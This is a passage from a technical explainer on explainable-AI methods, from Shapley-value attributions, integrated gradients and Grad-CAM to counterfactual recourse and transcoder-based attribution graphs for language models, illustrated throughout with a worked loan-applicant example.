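Conditional averaging avoids those inputs, but exact shares need a separate distribution for each of the 2^d coalitions, and engineers must estimate these from limited data. The shares also depend on which columns count as features, so two auditors could report different figures for what is effectively the same model. Suppose a prediction is 12 points above average, and those points appear only when features A and B are both known. A and B then get 6 points each. If the dataset also holds an exact copy of B, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give 8 points to A and 2 each to B and its copy.

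*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option. The method sets a feature to its value and lets that change affect other features as it would in the world. For example, setting the season to summer also makes warm days more likely. A feature can then get credit for its indirect effects, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

Ada wants to know what the lender's formula does with the details she entered, so interventional averaging suits her question. Conditional averaging suits an auditor who suspects that a seemingly harmless column carries information about a legally protected trait. If software reports "SHAP values" without naming the averaging method, neither of them can tell which question the values answer.

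### The cost of exact values, and how SHAP avoids it

Computing exact shares requires the value of every coalition. Three features have 8 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and 30 have over a billion. With background data, each coalition's value is an average over many queries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at around 20 features.

The simplest shortcut is to sample the orders in which features can join. The software shuffles the features, starts from a background case, switches the features to Ada's values one at a time in the shuffled order, and records how much each switch changes the score. Each feature's average change over many shuffles approaches its exact share. Halving the typical error takes four times as many shuffles.

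Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression. Its steps resemble LIME's:

1. The software draws coalitions at random and computes the value of each.
2. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that takes Ada's value.
3. It gives a coalition of size s the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
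4. It fits a weighted sum to the values and reports the coefficients as the shares.

With 10 features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the software forces the fit to match both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all coalitions with these weights returns the exact Shapley values. LIME's distance-based weights do not have this property. Even a perfect Kernel SHAP fit is still affected by any flaws in the choice of background data or averaging.

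TreeSHAP is a fast, exact method for decision trees and collections of them. It moves down each tree and tracks how all the coalitions would divide at every branch, instead of querying them one by one. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. A collection of 1,000 trees with 100 leaves and a depth of 10 takes on the order of 10 million steps, even with hundreds of features. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a version that approximates conditional averages from the training cases that reached each branch. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two versions give different shares whenever features are correlated, so "exact" refers only to the arithmetic.

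### When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one

Huang and Marques-Silva compared exact Shapley values with a logical definition of which features matter to a prediction. Fixing certain sets of features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose the guarantee if any member were removed. Their magazine article *Explainability is Not a Game* calls all other features irrelevant, because they can take any value without affecting the prediction.

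*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that the two measures can conflict badly. A relevant feature can get a share of zero while an irrelevant one gets a share above zero. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand. With its adjustable number set to 1, the model is:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
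|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the case to explain. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so the first feature is relevant and the second is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0. It becomes 1 when only the first feature is known, 2 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are. The first feature therefore adds 1 if it becomes known first and subtracts 1 if it becomes known second, so its average share is 0. The second feature adds 2 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its average share is 1.

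More computing power would not help, since these values are already exact. Ada's earlier example is a milder case. Her debt got a share of zero when she was compared with the reference applicant with a debt of 15, although paying off 5 thousand would get her the loan.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the examples use the well-established version of Shapley values and that there are very many such examples, in response to the objection that they cover only one of several versions. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* extends the criticism to single baselines. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds an example with continuous features and outputs, so the problem also affects models that don't treat category labels as numbers.

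The critics have narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a preliminary version of the magazine article, called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed only the value function, and proposed a replacement and a way to estimate it. They point out that researchers who measure voting power have used a different value function since the 1950s, which gives a coalition 1 if it can carry the vote and 0 otherwise. If a coalition of features "carries the vote" when it guarantees the prediction, the first feature in the table gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0, as logic suggests.

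The same rule would give each of Ada's three features one third of her refusal, because only all three together guarantee it. She would learn that each one matters but not by how many points. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since each answers the question its assumptions define. On that view, the zero in the table is a true statement about averages, and the mistake is to read it as "this feature does not matter". Many users do read shares that way, so the criticism is serious in practice. But these constructed examples do not show how often models trained on real data behave like this.

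### Gradients

The gradient lists how sensitive the output is to each feature at one point. For Ada, the sensitivity is +1 for each extra thousand of income and −1 for each extra thousand of debt. The gradient has no entry for the late payment, because she cannot have a fraction of a late payment.

The gradient misses the drop at a debt of 10, as did the narrow line that Ada's adviser fitted. If extended to that debt, the gradient predicts a score of 10, but the model gives 30.

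Engineers like gradients because one backward pass through a neural network gives the output's sensitivity to every input. This works even for an image classifier with 150,000 input numbers, for which exact Shapley values would be infeasible. To draw a saliency map, the software takes the score for one class, such as "dog", and computes its gradient with respect to each pixel's three colour values. The largest absolute value of the three sets the pixel's brightness in the map. These maps are often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

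### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses sensitivities to work out contributions. Its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The computation has four steps:

1. The engineer chooses a baseline, such as a black image.
2. The software generates a series of inputs along the straight line from the baseline to the real input.
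3. It computes the gradient at each of them.
4. For each feature, it averages these gradients and multiplies the result by the feature's total change.

If the model's output changes without jumps, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. A feature that the model ignores gets zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. The method therefore cannot show anything about a network's mechanism beyond what its behaviour already shows. Janzing and colleagues cite a proof that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that follows a straight line treats interchangeable features equally.

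The baseline matters as much as it does for Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets none and the second gets all of it. In an image, any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline gets no credit, so a black baseline gives none to the black pixels in a picture of a black cat.

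Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model multiplies the first input by the square of the second, and both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values give each input 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second, because the output is more sensitive to the second input all along the path from the baseline.

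The method does not suit Ada's lender. Suppose an engineer lets the late payment grow gradually from 0 to 1 and scales the deduction to match. Starting from the reference applicant with a debt of 5, the method then gives each of the three features −10. The total is −30, but the real gap is −40. The missing 10 points come from a sudden drop halfway along the path, where the debt passes 10 and no gradient exists. In an ordinary decision tree, the output changes only through such jumps, so every attribution would be zero.

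### Heat maps from Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The last of these layers produces feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record where in the picture one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017, builds its heat map from these grids instead of from pixels:

1. The software takes the network's score for the class of interest, before the scores become probabilities.
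2. It computes the gradient of that score for every cell of every feature map.
3. It averages the gradients within each map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together.
5. It sets negative cells to zero, since they count against the class.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and overlays it in colour.

Suppose one map has a 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and another has a 3 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, so only the top left is highlighted.

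Grad-CAM multiplies how strongly a pattern is present by how sensitive the score is, on average, to that pattern, so the result is neither a contribution nor a pure sensitivity. The method has no baseline, and its heat does not add up to the score. The maps are blurry. If the last grid is 7 by 7 and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. When a picture contains several objects of the same kind, the heat may cover only one of them. Researchers have also found that scrambling a network's parameters changes some types of heat map very little.

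An ordinary heat map shows which parts of a test picture influenced a network's prediction, but not which training data led the network to use them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) highlighted regions of the training pictures instead. For one training picture and one test picture, they computed how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on each, and measured how well the two changes aligned. They then took the gradient of that alignment with respect to the pixels of the training picture. When a training picture contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person if the test picture showed a person and the dog if it showed a dog. To check the maps, Bacha and George masked parts of training pictures and retrained the network, which is a stronger test than judging the maps by eye.

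### Bias from removed inputs

SHAP and LIME measure how a prediction changes when an input is missing, but most models have no way to leave one out. The software therefore substitutes something, such as black squares for parts of an image or a placeholder for a word. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a full brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, it classified the scan as healthy. An attribution method would wrongly attribute the tumour diagnosis partly to the blacked-out regions.

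The errors tend to go in one direction, so researchers call the effect missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often the model chooses each class on complete inputs and on masked ones. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking made the model classify ten tumours as healthy and ten healthy scans as tumours, the class totals would stay the same and the measured bias would be zero.

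Earlier remedies filled the gaps with realistic content, retrained the model on masked inputs or redesigned it. Sridhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and corrected its outputs. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's class scores by a small table of numbers and adds a constant to each. It learns these numbers by trying to predict from a masked input the class that the model chose for the complete input. With two classes there are only six numbers to learn, and training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Since the bias grows as more of the input is masked, the best results came from using separate corrections for different amounts of masking.

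Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, tables of patient data and medical exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. The correction consistently reduced the bias and often matched or beat remedies that require more computation. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest with the correction were also better able to preserve the original prediction by themselves. But MCal learns to restore the original answer even when the mask has covered the tumour and the answer should change. The resulting explanation also describes the model together with its correction, which is not quite the model that doctors use.

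### Attributions for language models

A language model's input is a prompt made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output may be a page of text instead of a score. Attribution methods divide a number among the inputs, so they need a numerical measure of that text. TokenSHAP removes random sets of tokens from the prompt, runs the model on the rest and measures how similar each answer is to the original. A token's share is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that do not.

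This requires a lot of computation, and the results are hard to read. A prompt of 50 tokens has about a thousand trillion coalitions, so the method has to rely on a tiny sample of them. It then spreads small shares over many fragments of words. SyntaxSHAP restricts the coalitions to follow the grammar of the sentence, so that a phrase such as "descending order" stays together. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a method for models that write or summarise computer code. It divides the prompt into larger meaningful units, such as the description of the task and each separate requirement. A prompt with five units has only 32 coalitions. If a requirement gets almost no share, the programmer knows to check whether the model ignored it or would have met it anyway.

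To test the method, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and kept only insertions that left the model's output unchanged. FeatureSHAP gave this text shares close to zero, and did better than random scores or those assigned by a language model. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because they had chosen text that could be removed from the full prompt without changing the output. The 37 professionals in their survey found the explanations meaningful.

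The shares depend on how the software measures similarity, much as Ada's depend on the reference applicant. A measure that counts shared words may score two programs as nearly identical even though a single changed symbol makes one fail. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so part of any share may be due to chance unless the software repeats each query.

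## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whose income of £30,000 was too low for a loan and who would have got it with £45,000. By the usual definition, the changed input must also be the nearest one that works, so finding it is an optimisation problem:

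minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ that get the desired outcome

Here x is the person's real input and d is a measure of distance. While an attribution compares Ada with a chosen baseline, a counterfactual compares her with the nearest version of herself that the lender would have approved. The important choice is therefore the distance measure rather than the baseline.

For a neural network f and a target score y′, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

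λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters. This search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input:

1. The software starts from a random input x′.
2. It changes x′ in small steps that make the sum smaller.
3. It raises λ, which makes missing the target more costly, and repeats the second step until the score is close enough to the target.
4. It does all this again from other starting points and keeps the best result.

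Attackers use nearly the same calculation as the search for counterfactuals to find tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, and Wachter and colleagues took this as a warning that a counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as close to the original.

### The case for leaving the model closed

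Wachter and colleagues wrote while lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Even the small network in their experiments had 941 weights. A person can use a counterfactual without knowing any of those weights, and the company can keep its model secret.

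They also thought counterfactuals were safer for laypeople than local surrogates, whose limits are hard to explain. Mittelstadt and colleagues also draw on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that a counterfactual answers that kind of question.

### Three true statements about Ada's refusal

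Ada has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and a late payment, and she needs a score of 20. Any one of three changes would have been enough:

- With a debt of 10, she would have scored 30.
- With no late payment, she would have scored 25.
- With an income of 55, she would have scored exactly 20.

All three statements are true, but none of them shows that the late payment matters only when the debt is above 10. Suppose another lender, with the same pass mark, uses this formula:

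score = income + 30 − 3 × debt − 20 (the last term for any applicant with a late payment)

Ada scores 5 here too, and the same three changes would get her the loan. Under both formulas, a debt slightly above 10 or an income slightly below 55 would not be enough. But the second formula treats debt and late payments separately. If Ada's income slips to 35 while she is paying her debt down to 10, the first lender gives her 25 points and approves the loan, while the second gives her 15 and refuses it. Ada cannot tell from the three counterfactuals which lender she is dealing with.

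### How the measure of distance picks the explanation

If the lender gives Ada only the nearest counterfactual, which of the three she gets depends on the measure of distance. The table assumes the software records a late payment as 1 and a clean record as 0.

| Measure of distance | No late payment | Debt of 10 | Income of 55 | What Ada is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers, money in thousands | 1 | 5 | 15 | No late payment |
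| Raw numbers, money in millions | 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Debt of 10 |
| Each change divided by the feature's spread | undefined | 1.25 | 1 | Income of 55 |

The last row uses the measure Wachter and colleagues recommend, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of applicants from the median applicant) and adds up the results. The example assumes a deviation of 15 for income and 4 for debt. If fewer than half of the applicants have a late payment, the deviation for that feature is zero, so the lender has to make up a number or leave the feature out.

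Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real data. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, using squared distance on the raw numbers produced an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. The recommended measure left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

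In practice the lender or its software supplier chooses the measure. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that firms could use this power for their own benefit. A lender that fears disputes about its records, for example, could pick a measure that never selects the late payment. A wide spread of incomes among applicants does not make it any easier for Ada to get a raise, so dividing by the spread is less neutral than it looks. A well-meaning lender would have to learn a lot about her life to know which change suits her, and she would lose some privacy as a result.

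Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual, some local and some global, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same local type.

### The nearest counterfactual and the one a search finds

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that most methods find a close counterfactual but not necessarily the closest, because they usually search by rules of thumb, such as combining and mutating candidate inputs.

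A search that follows the slope can miss a closer counterfactual, as Ada's case shows. Suppose the deviations are 12 for income and 10 for debt. For small changes, raising income then adds more points per unit of distance than lowering debt, so the search can stop at an income of 55, a distance of 1.25. A debt of 10 is only 0.5 away, but the slope at a debt of 15 does not reflect the 20 points she would regain there. The explanation would still be true, but Ada would think she needed 15 thousand more in income when paying off 5 thousand of debt would be enough.

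A failed search does not prove that no suitable change exists, because the software may have missed one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) solved this problem for linear models in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, using integer programming, a form of exact optimisation over discrete choices. In under a tenth of a second, their software either finds the easiest change on a grid of allowed values or proves that none exists there. They considered extending the method to more complex models through a local linear approximation, but the software could then no longer prove that no change exists.

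### From a changed input to something a person can do

The nearest approved input may be ten years younger. Ustun and colleagues therefore searched over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(a) over all feasible actions a for which the model approves x + a

Feasible actions exclude changes to fixed features, such as age, and changes in impossible directions, such as giving up a doctorate. One way Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of an action is by the largest shift in any feature, counted in percentiles of the population. The software repeats the search with different combinations of features to build a list, which they call a flipset, of separate ways to reverse the decision.

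The same search can be used to audit a model for recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a credit model on data from 30,000 people, with a progressively stronger penalty for using more features. The error rate hardly changed, but the strictest versions left some people with no recourse, and the median change required of the rest rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggested replacing it with a feature for recent defaults. In a second experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median change required of young adults was then 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the training data included them.

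These actions still treat each feature as something a person can change without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that real actions have side effects. In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a raise of only $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which brings her to exactly $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

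Good advice can also fail because changing one feature can change another. If Ada sells the van she needs for work to pay off 5 thousand, and her income drops to 28, she scores 18 and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the intended input only if the changed features don't affect any others in the model.

Their alternative, causal recourse, looks for the action that requires the least effort once its consequences are taken into account. It calculates these consequences from a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. For 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks, following advice based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. Causal recourse could not have required more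 effort in this test, because it searches a wider range of options and the test assumed that its causal equations were right, whereas in practice they are approximations. The size of the differences still suggests that it can save a lot of effort.

### Changing the prediction and changing the truth

A flipset that Ustun and colleagues computed for a typical 28-year-old included using slightly more of the available credit, 36.63% instead of 35.89%. That might change the model's decision, but it seems unlikely to make anyone a safer borrower. Ada could similarly borrow 5 thousand from a friend to bring her recorded debt down to 10 thousand. The lender would approve her, although she would owe as much as before.

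König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the prediction acceptance and a change in the real outcome improvement. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Cough drops may get an infected visitor past the model, but only something like a vaccination lowers the risk of infection. The three approaches set different conditions:

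| Method | What it searches for | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | the nearest changed input | the model approves that input |
| Causal recourse | the cheapest action | the model probably approves the person afterwards |
| Improvement-focused recourse | the cheapest action | the person probably qualifies in reality afterwards |

Improvement-focused recourse therefore recommends only actions that affect causes of the outcome. If the model's probabilities are accurate for people who have taken such actions, an action that is likely to make someone qualified is also likely to get them approved. When an action makes someone qualified with probability γ and the model approves people whose predicted probability of being qualified is above t, the chance of approval is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance is at least 90%.

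König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup simulated a company that predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Counterfactuals and causal recourse produced only advice to adjust the applicant's profile, such as by publishing more changes, and almost none of the applicants became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse produced advice to get a degree or more experience. This takes far more effort, so an applicant who needs a job next month may prefer to adjust their profile. Improvement-focused recourse also needs correct causal knowledge, which the simulation provided but lenders and employers seldom have.

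### Why advice expires

Suppose Ada pays her debt down to 10, but by then the lender has retrained its model and the debt limit has moved to 9. She scores 40 − 10 − 20 = 10, and the lender refuses her again. This can happen even without new data. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the same data can produce many equally good models that give different results for particular people. In the 2022 simulations, other models trained on the same data seldom accepted people who had followed counterfactual or causal advice, but nearly always accepted those who had followed improvement-focused advice. Ada could protect herself against small shifts by paying off a little more than the minimum.

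Advice can also stop working when many people follow it and the company then retrains its model on their data, a problem examined in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025). For example, if unqualified applicants inflate their GitHub activity, activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it. Advice is performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone the old one would have accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

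They proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail this test in only two ways. Either it tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or who is told to do what depends on such effects, through the model or the way advice is chosen. The second problem can make advice fail even when it avoids the first. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree. Those who do are mostly people with little ability to work independently, and only 18% of them end up qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share of degree-holders falls to about 43%, and the updated model rejects all degree-holders.

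In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and one real dataset of college grades, improvement-focused advice kept its acceptance rate after retraining. The rate for counterfactuals and causal recourse fell sharply, by nearly 80% on the college data. König, Fokkema and colleagues designed the experiments so that changing an effect was always easier than changing a cause, so the results show how bad the problem can get but don't measure how common it is.

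When places are limited, people can do everything they were advised to do and still miss out, even if the model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes this happening because others followed the same advice or a stronger candidate arrived. The paper presents a program trained by trial and error to set targets that should remain sufficient for a stated period. A target that stays valid for longer may be harder to reach.

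Companies may hesitate to guarantee their advice. As König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup note, a lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't make applicants more likely to repay commits itself to approving people it expects to default. But if the lender neither guarantees its advice nor says when it expires, Ada may spend a year paying off debt and still not get the loan.

### Exact about one input

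Counterfactuals avoid approximation in the narrow sense that anyone with access to the model can enter the changed input and see whether the outcome changes, so they need no fidelity score. This holds only if the search for the counterfactual used the model itself. For example, the wide line that Ada's adviser fitted to the lender's scores reached the pass mark at a debt of about 11.8 thousand, but a debt of that size does not pass under the lender's own model.

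Even a correct counterfactual covers only one input. An anchor applies to everyone who meets its conditions, but "approved with a debt of 10" does not establish the outcome for a debt of 9 or a different income. Most readers will assume that less debt is at least as good, which is true of Ada's lender but does not follow from the statement. A proof also shows that counterfactuals can be uninformative about a model's behaviour on other inputs.

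A counterfactual can leave out a feature that the model uses. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues listed counterfactuals for five students. For the two black students, the nearest input that gave an average prediction also changed their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, so anyone who saw only those would have had no sign that the network used it. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating such an omission as evidence that the network did not use race.

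More counterfactuals would reveal more about the model, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough of them would eventually expose the model itself. Firms that value secrecy are therefore unlikely to provide them. Ustun and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that tried to reconstruct the company Schufa's credit score from data that the public contributed. Ada would need only the decision for a late payer with an income of 35 and a debt of 10 to tell her two possible lenders apart, but the lender would have to be willing to give it.

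## Explanations built from a model's internal parts

Counterfactuals, like most post-hoc explanations, describe what a model does but not how it does it. To find out how a neural network computes an output, engineers have to look at its activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. They can record every activation exactly, but each layer often has thousands, and most have no meaning that a person could state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, therefore rewrite the activations in terms of parts that people can name. They approximate both when they rewrite the activations and when they name the parts.

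### Concepts that people choose

In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive an image classifier is to a concept that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, it takes four steps:

1. The user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. The software records one layer's activations for all of them and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups.
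3. The direction that leads most directly from the random group to the striped group is the concept vector.
4. For each zebra picture, the software checks whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it does.

TCAV relies on gradients, so like them it describes only small changes. It also finds only what the user thought to look for. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds that collecting the examples by hand limits its use. Later methods find concepts automatically but struggle to find a set complete enough to recover the model's prediction.

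Concept bottleneck models, named by Koh and colleagues in 2020, build the concepts into the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) explains that one layer has a single unit for each concept and that the final prediction uses only those units. A bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird has a red beak and a striped wing, then choose a species from a weighted sum of those estimates. Anyone can read the weights, but the training pictures must be labeled with the concepts as well as the species.

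The units may also carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call leakage. De Santis and colleagues found an extreme case in an earlier method, which identified bird species almost as accurately as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. It did so even when they replaced the concepts with random words. The method had searched for each concept only in pictures of certain species, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species.

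### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also search for the concepts a network has learned by itself. Examining single units works poorly because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many units. Researchers call these patterns features, but here they are called internal features to distinguish them from inputs such as Ada's income.

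A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations a into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction â. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ hⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features.

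The penalty makes the list readable but also causes some of the error. Suppose the activations consist of a single direction of length 1 at a strength of 3, and λ is 1. The sum (3 − h)² + h is smallest when h is 2.5, so the autoencoder understates the feature by 0.5. It would omit a feature with a strength below 0.5. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead, but they still reconstruct activations imperfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training rewards directions that people can understand.

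### The replacement model

A sparse autoencoder approximates the network's state at one point, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the computation by learning to produce a layer's output from its input. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later layer.

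They trained it to minimise the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

Here a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the combined length of its output directions, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the total is close to a count of the active features.

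Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original network with transcoder outputs in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80% confident. Errors build up because each layer works on inputs that earlier errors have changed. *DifFRACT* (2026) shows the effect of such errors in an image generator, which kept the composition and style of its pictures but lost textures, small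 objects and sharp edges when all 32 of its MLPs were replaced.

To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. For each MLP, they compute the difference between its real output and the transcoder's, and add this error term back as a constant. They also freeze some scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each position to each other position. The local replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt because the error terms, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, make up for whatever the transcoders miss.

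An exact match of this kind proves very little. Someone could explain Ada's score as "income minus debt, plus an error term". Income minus debt is 25 and her score is 5, so an error term of −20 makes the explanation match exactly. But the error term hides the deduction that led to her being denied the loan. If she reduced her debt to 10, the explanation would give her 10 points with the error term held at −20, while the lender's model would give her 30.

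### An attribution graph for one prompt

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it works out the state first. An attribution graph, which maps the steps from prompt to output, takes five steps to build:

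1. The software runs the prompt and builds the local replacement model.
2. It creates a node for each token in the prompt, each active internal feature at each position, each error term and each likely output token.
3. It connects the nodes. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier node multiplied by the weight between the two. Freezing has made these effects linear, so the connections into a feature add up to its total input.
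4. It removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This usually cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Another path leads directly from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

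Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace the computation back beyond them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. For one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With transcoders whose features each wrote to only one layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for the method, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on two small open models.

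Building a graph is fast once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds to a minute or two for the open Qwen-3 models.

### Testing the graph on the original model

As Šekrst and Geld stress, the graph primarily explains the substitute model. To test whether it also holds for the original, researchers change features inside the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

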